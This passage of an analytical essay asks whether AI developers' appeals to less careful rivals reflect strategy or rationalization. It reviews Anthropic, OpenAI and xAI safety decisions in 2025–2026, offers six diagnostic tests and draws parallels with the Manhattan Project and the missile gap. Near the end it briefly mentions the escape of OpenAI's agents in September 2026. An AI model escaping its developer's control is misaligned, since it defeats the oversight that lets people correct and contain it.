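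xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the launch publicly. They had an interest in making a rival look careless, but the missing document was easy for anyone to verify. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz reports a later remark by Musk that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety.

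In both cases a company asked the public to trust tests that it hadn't yet described. This lowers the standard of public proof, whatever the company's own staff had seen. Rivals can then cite the missing documents as evidence that their competitors are careless, which is one way the competitor argument gains support.

### When developers held back

In May 2025, only days after narrowing a rule, Anthropic made its most cautious decision of the year by releasing Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it calls ASL-3, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and it treated this uncertainty as a reason for more protection, where a company looking for an excuse would have waited for proof of danger.

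Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had exempted only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. The argument is plausible, but this is the clearest case of Anthropic loosening a written requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

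When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It wasn't sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

This is a strong counterexample for two reasons. Mowshowitz notes that cyberattacks aren't among the core dangers covered in Anthropic's risk reports, so the company seems to have held the model back over a risk those reports weren't built around. METR's standard tests had also reached their limit with this model, which shows that a developer can still choose caution when that happens. However, the evidence of danger was unusually plain, because a working attack on real software is hard to explain away. A company has more room for motivated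 reasoning when it has to judge how much its own research has sped up.

Mowshowitz describes a second model that Anthropic kept from the public in 2026, known only as Model 2. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have built it for internal work or thought it too dangerous to release. Keeping it internal would have protected customers from misuse, but it does little to reduce the risk from automated research, because Anthropic could still speed up its own AI development with a better research assistant than any it sold.

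### Where competitors appear in the record

| Case | Explanation the evidence best supports | Whether anyone cited competitors at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | A looser standard, with a plausible reason | Not in its stated reasons |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Uninformative tests, followed by too strong a conclusion | Not in METR's summary of the argument |
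| Anthropic revises its research threshold, April and July 2026 | A badly defined threshold | Not in its stated reasons |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Uninformative tests, and a threshold too precise for the data | The report discussed marginal risk, but the "low" ratings are for absolute risk |
| OpenAI shortens testing, 2025 | A looser standard, which OpenAI disputes | Yes, in the Financial Times report |
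| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A looser standard for publishing evidence | Indirectly, as a reason for faster launches |
| xAI releases Grok 4, July 2025 | A looser standard for publishing evidence | Only by critics, who worked for rivals |

Competitors appear mostly as a reason for moving faster or for keeping information secret. Anthropic didn't mention them among its reasons for changing its research threshold. This is only weak evidence against the charge that competition lowered its standard of proof, because biased people usually don't notice their bias and so wouldn't record it in a list of changes.

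Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. On that reading, the people deciding whether research had become dangerously fast worked for a company whose plan depended on speeding it up.

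## How to tell a strategic judgment from a rationalization

Biased people seldom know that they are biased, so a developer's sincerity can't show whether it is using the competitor argument honestly. Outsiders can still check whether it behaves like a developer that means what it says. Six questions help, because honest strategists and rationalizers would tend to answer them differently:

1. Does the developer's conclusion change when its rival falls behind or disappears?
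2. Does it state its absolute risk apart from any comparison with rivals?
3. Would it accept the same argument from a rival?
4. Has it checked its claims about how careful its rivals are?
5. Has it paid a price for restraint or coordination?
6. Did it change its standards before or after it knew the results?

No single test is decisive. Suppose 80 percent of honest strategists would pass one of these tests, and so would 40 percent of self-deceived ones. An observer who starts at even odds should then put the chance that a strategist is honest at 67 percent after a pass and 25 percent after a failure. A second pass would raise it to 80 percent if the two tests were independent, but they might not be, because a good public relations department could produce both passes.

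### How each test can mislead

A developer that builds only because of a careless rival should slow down once that rival drops out. An honest developer may still carry on because another careless rival has appeared, or because it always had a second reason, such as studying large models to make them safer. In the second case, it should be able to show that it gave that reason early on. A self-deceived developer may also slow down, but only because it no longer has to hurry to keep its customers.

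Stating absolute risk separately from the comparison with rivals makes it harder to present "safer than the rival" as "safe". But an honest developer may refuse to give an estimate because it has no figure it can defend, or because the details would help attackers. A self-deceived developer can publish an estimate that is too low because wishful thinking shaped its choices about testing. It can also give a frightening figure for AI in general while saying little about the model it is about to sell.

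One test is whether a developer would accept the same argument from a rival. A developer that really is more careful can fairly reject its rival's version, but its reasons should convince someone who works for neither company. A self-deceived developer can still pass the test by agreeing that every company may race because the others do, which is consistent but leaves them all racing.

An honest developer may be unable to check how careful a rival is because the rival's next model is secret, while a self-deceived one may look very hard, but only for bad news. In the JFK Library's panel transcript *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that American Air Force officers gave slide shows during the Cold War that included a medieval tower in Siberia and pointed out that it could contain a missile.

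Giving up revenue or a lead for safety is evidence that a developer doesn't always find a reason to go ahead. But an honest strategist who believes that any delay would hand customers to someone worse shouldn't make that sacrifice. A self-deceived developer may make a modest sacrifice and then feel entitled to take a larger risk, as Bartling and colleagues suspected of some participants who had behaved well in an earlier round.

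Outsiders should be suspicious if a developer loosens a standard after seeing a bad result. But some thresholds are badly set, and an honest developer may notice this only when a model is about to cross one. A self-deceived developer can also escape this suspicion by changing the rule early, if its staff can guess how the next model will do, or by writing a rule so vague that it never needs changing.

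### The German bomb

Twice in the history of nuclear weapons, Americans raced a rival that turned out to have almost nothing. Historians can therefore see what people did when their reason for racing disappeared.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938 and the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. But by late 1942 the Germans had concluded that trying to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never had a bomb program like America's Manhattan Project.

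General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that they had no bomb and weren't likely to get one soon. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that by the summer of 1942 British intelligence knew Germany was sending its heavy water, a material used in reactor research, to a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig, but didn't tell the Americans. Those destinations suggested small experiments. If the Americans had known about them, they might have suspected earlier that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, though this evidence alone couldn't have ruled out a bomb project.

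Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on a bomb in England in 1939 because he thought the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using one. In January 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that two months later he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. He also saw how long the Americans were taking and reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to finish first.

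In October 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that according to intelligence reports the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat then decided to leave, as he explained in 1989 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. The historian who interviewed him was surprised that anyone had known so early, and said Los Alamos as a whole didn't hear until much later. Memory may have altered some details. For instance, Rotblat remembered in the interview that Groves had called the Soviets one purpose of the project rather than its real purpose.

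The museum describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. He left when the rival disappeared, as an honest strategist would, but Groves's remark had given him another reason to go, so nobody can tell whether the news about Germany would have been enough on its own. His departure was also unlikely to influence anyone else, because security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They had a file accusing him of spying, and they imposed the ban even though he showed that the accusation was false. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

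At the end of 1944, many who stayed could therefore say they didn't know whether Germany had a bomb. This excuse was weaker for anyone who had thought about the cost as Rotblat had, and it no longer applied once Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Rotblat gathered from conversations that the most common reason for staying on the project was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He may have judged them harshly because he had made the opposite choice, though he admitted that he might join such a project again in a similar situation.

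Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it was separate from the competitor argument because it didn't depend on anyone else building a bomb. Alex Wellerstein, a historian quoted in *The Race for the Bomb*, says the project's goal changed gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. He thinks this change makes some of the scientists who later opposed the bomb seem to have changed their minds when they hadn't.

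In early 1945 Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, called a meeting to get his colleagues to reconsider why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, advised him not to hold it, then came and dominated the discussion. The twenty or so people there agreed that they should demonstrate the bomb before governments set up the United Nations. Otherwise, they feared, the military would keep it secret and diplomats would plan the peace without knowing about it.

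In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization". It was a respectable argument, and he did favour a demonstration. But its deadline was the conference that founded the United Nations, which ran from April to June 1945, and Los Alamos didn't test a bomb until July. By then the scientists' new reason for continuing also no longer applied, but they kept working.

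Richard Feynman, another physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC in 1981 that after Germany's defeat it hadn't occurred to him to reconsider why he was still working on the bomb. He had stopped asking whether to continue, so he was neither making a strategic judgment nor rationalizing.

The physicist Edward Teller gave a different account of the race in an interview with the Academy of Achievement. He said that Los Alamos had feared the Nazis would get the bomb first, but had in fact made sure America got it before the Soviet Union. The Soviets were a real competitor, and they tested a bomb in 1949, almost four years before American experts expected it, according to the historian Houghton. But they caught up partly by using spies at Los Alamos to copy what the Americans had built to beat Germany.

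### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite. American analysts predicted that the Soviets would have around 200 ICBMs by 1961, and some officials feared that they could destroy most of America's bombers in a surprise attack. Kaplan told the JFK Library panel that the Soviets had four ICBMs in 1961.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates reasonable but mistaken. The agency is judging estimates it helped write, but Soviet leaders did try to mislead it. According to the historian Tim Naftali, they repeatedly flew the same bombers past foreign observers at a 1955 air show.

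That trick contributed to an earlier scare about a "bomber gap". When CIA analysts showed that the Soviets couldn't be building 500 bombers, other analysts concluded that they must be building missiles instead. According to Kaplan, their estimate stayed at 500. Kaplan added that the Air Force had an interest in high estimates, because they justified buying more American bombers and missiles.

In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50. The United States had 42 ICBMs that summer, so even by his estimate the missile gap had almost closed.

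That month Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was planning for 1,000 of the new Minuteman ICBMs by 1967. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed increasing the total of ICBMs and submarine missiles from 122 to 1,887. He based this on what the United States would need to hit back after a Soviet attack. His list of targets for 1967 included 400 to 1,100 hardened missile sites, although he wrote that there was no evidence yet that the Soviets were hardening any. He also wanted to be ready if the Soviets built more than expected, but was confident he would find out in time to respond.

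McNamara's plan only partly fails the test. He turned down proposals from the Air Force and Navy that would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. He also had a reason to want a large force even if the United States wasn't behind, which was to have enough missiles survive an attack to limit the damage from a second one.

By November most of the advisers reviewing the defence budget thought the planned force exceeded what military needs could justify, especially given the newer intelligence. Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that they also asked whether it might provoke the Soviets into building more. McNamara wanted 100 more fixed Minutemen in the next budget, while the Air Force wanted 600. Taylor also warned that much of the public had come to believe security required ever more missiles. According to Naftali, when Kennedy asked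 McNamara why they had to buy so many, the answer was political. So the fear continued to affect the budget after officials knew it was unfounded.

On tape, McNamara blamed the myth of the missile gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon," a good description of people engaged in motivated reasoning.

These two cases don't show that AI developers have no real rivals. Anyone can test the models those rivals sell, so the doubt is mostly about how careful the rivals are and what they haven't released. The Americans of the 1940s and 1950s feared what an enemy would do with a working weapon, while AI developers also worry that a rival will lose control of what it builds. AI developers can't judge a model's capability from photographs, the way Americans could count launch sites from satellite images. AI companies also earn money from their products, so they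 would have a reason to continue even without rivals, and acting on that reason needn't involve self-deception.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

The third developer is xAI, chosen because Musk founded it on an explicit version of the competitor argument. The grades are judgments based on public evidence up to early December 2026. Anthropic publishes the most about its decisions, so outsiders have more to praise and criticise.

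| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion changes without the rival | Untested, though it has made a written promise | Leans towards failing | Leans towards failing |
| States absolute risk separately | Mostly passes | Partly passes | Mostly fails |
| Would accept the argument from a rival | Mixed | Mixed | Leans towards failing |
| Has checked rivals' care | Partly passes | Partly passes | Fails on the public evidence |
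| Has paid a price | Passes | Passes since September 2026 | No known price |
| Set its standards before the results | Mixed | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |

OpenAI has come closest to no longer facing the rival it started with. Its founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and by March 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google was behind. OpenAI kept going, and Altman began to warn about unnamed companies and later about China. In OpenAI's defence, Google was still close and soon caught up. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 doesn't help settle whether its argument was a strategic judgment or a rationalization, because the company was responding to dangers in its own model.

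Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google to be careful with AI, then founded xAI because he didn't trust either of them. He may be right that OpenAI changed after he left, but that experience should have made him doubt that a new company would stay careful.

Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but this hasn't happened yet. It has also said from the start that safety researchers need large models, which would be a reason to build them even without rivals. So if its rivals disappeared and it kept building, that alone wouldn't show it had been rationalizing.

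Anthropic does best at stating absolute risk. In its risk reports, it rates the danger from its own models separately from any comparison with rivals, and it raised one rating in an August report. But "low" can cover a wide range of probabilities, and METR found that the public version of that report understated how fast research was accelerating. OpenAI disclosed that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, but it mainly classifies models by what they can do rather than how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. xAI set a fixed limit for misuse that doesn't depend on rivals, but the limit is based on how often a model refuses, not how much harm it might do.

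Amodei passed a version of the role-reversal test in September, when he treated the escape of OpenAI's agents as a warning about Anthropic's models too. He is less even-handed about China. A Chinese developer could say it must build advanced AI because the Americans are reckless, and Amodei would reject that argument because he fears what an authoritarian state would do with the technology. That may be a good reason, but it has little to do with which developer is more careful.

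OpenAI once promised in its Charter to help a careful rival, which was a strong form of accepting the "someone less careful" argument when another developer makes it. OpenAI has since dropped that promise from its principles, but it now asks every frontier developer to join it in refusing to build superintelligence that people can't control. Musk rejects OpenAI's claim to be the careful alternative to Google, although he once made that claim about OpenAI himself and now makes a similar one about xAI.

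Anthropic and OpenAI have each done some checking of whether competitors are less careful. In 2025 they ran alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, which weakens the claim that OpenAI is careless, though some other OpenAI models did worse. Anthropic has also tested DeepSeek's safeguards. These tests covered models already on sale, but the competitor argument is usually about the next model. Musk has cited private conversations and a complaint about how OpenAI trains its models, but no comparable test.

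The evidence that Anthropic has made sacrifices is strong. It delayed both Mythos and its next round of pretraining and moved staff to safety work, even if part of the pretraining delay was already scheduled. OpenAI's September pause was also a sacrifice, although the company had reportedly cut its testing time the year before. Musk backed a pause in 2023 and a slowdown in 2026, but xAI is not known to have delayed anything in either case.

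Anthropic's weakest point is its timing, because it changed both its security standard and its research threshold only days before it next had to apply them. But it has also acted without waiting for conclusive evidence. It gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution and declared the research threshold met based on a forecast.

OpenAI published the framework containing its competitor clause on April 15, 2025, and released o3 the next day. OpenAI must have had most of o3's test results by then, but nobody outside the company knows when it wrote the clause or whether the results influenced it. xAI's limit on restricted requests is in a framework dated August 2025, a month after Grok 4 launched, so it doesn't show which standard Grok 4 had to meet at launch.

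Dated drafts and internal messages would settle some of these questions, but a developer could also make its next decision easier to judge. Before testing a model, it could write down which rival it is worried about, what evidence would make it slow down and when it will reconsider. It could then give this statement to an outside evaluator to publish after the release. A developer could still write the statement dishonestly, but it couldn't name a different rival later without anyone noticing. It would also have to ask whether its original reason for building the model still held, which Feynman forgot to do with the atomic bomb after Germany was defeated.
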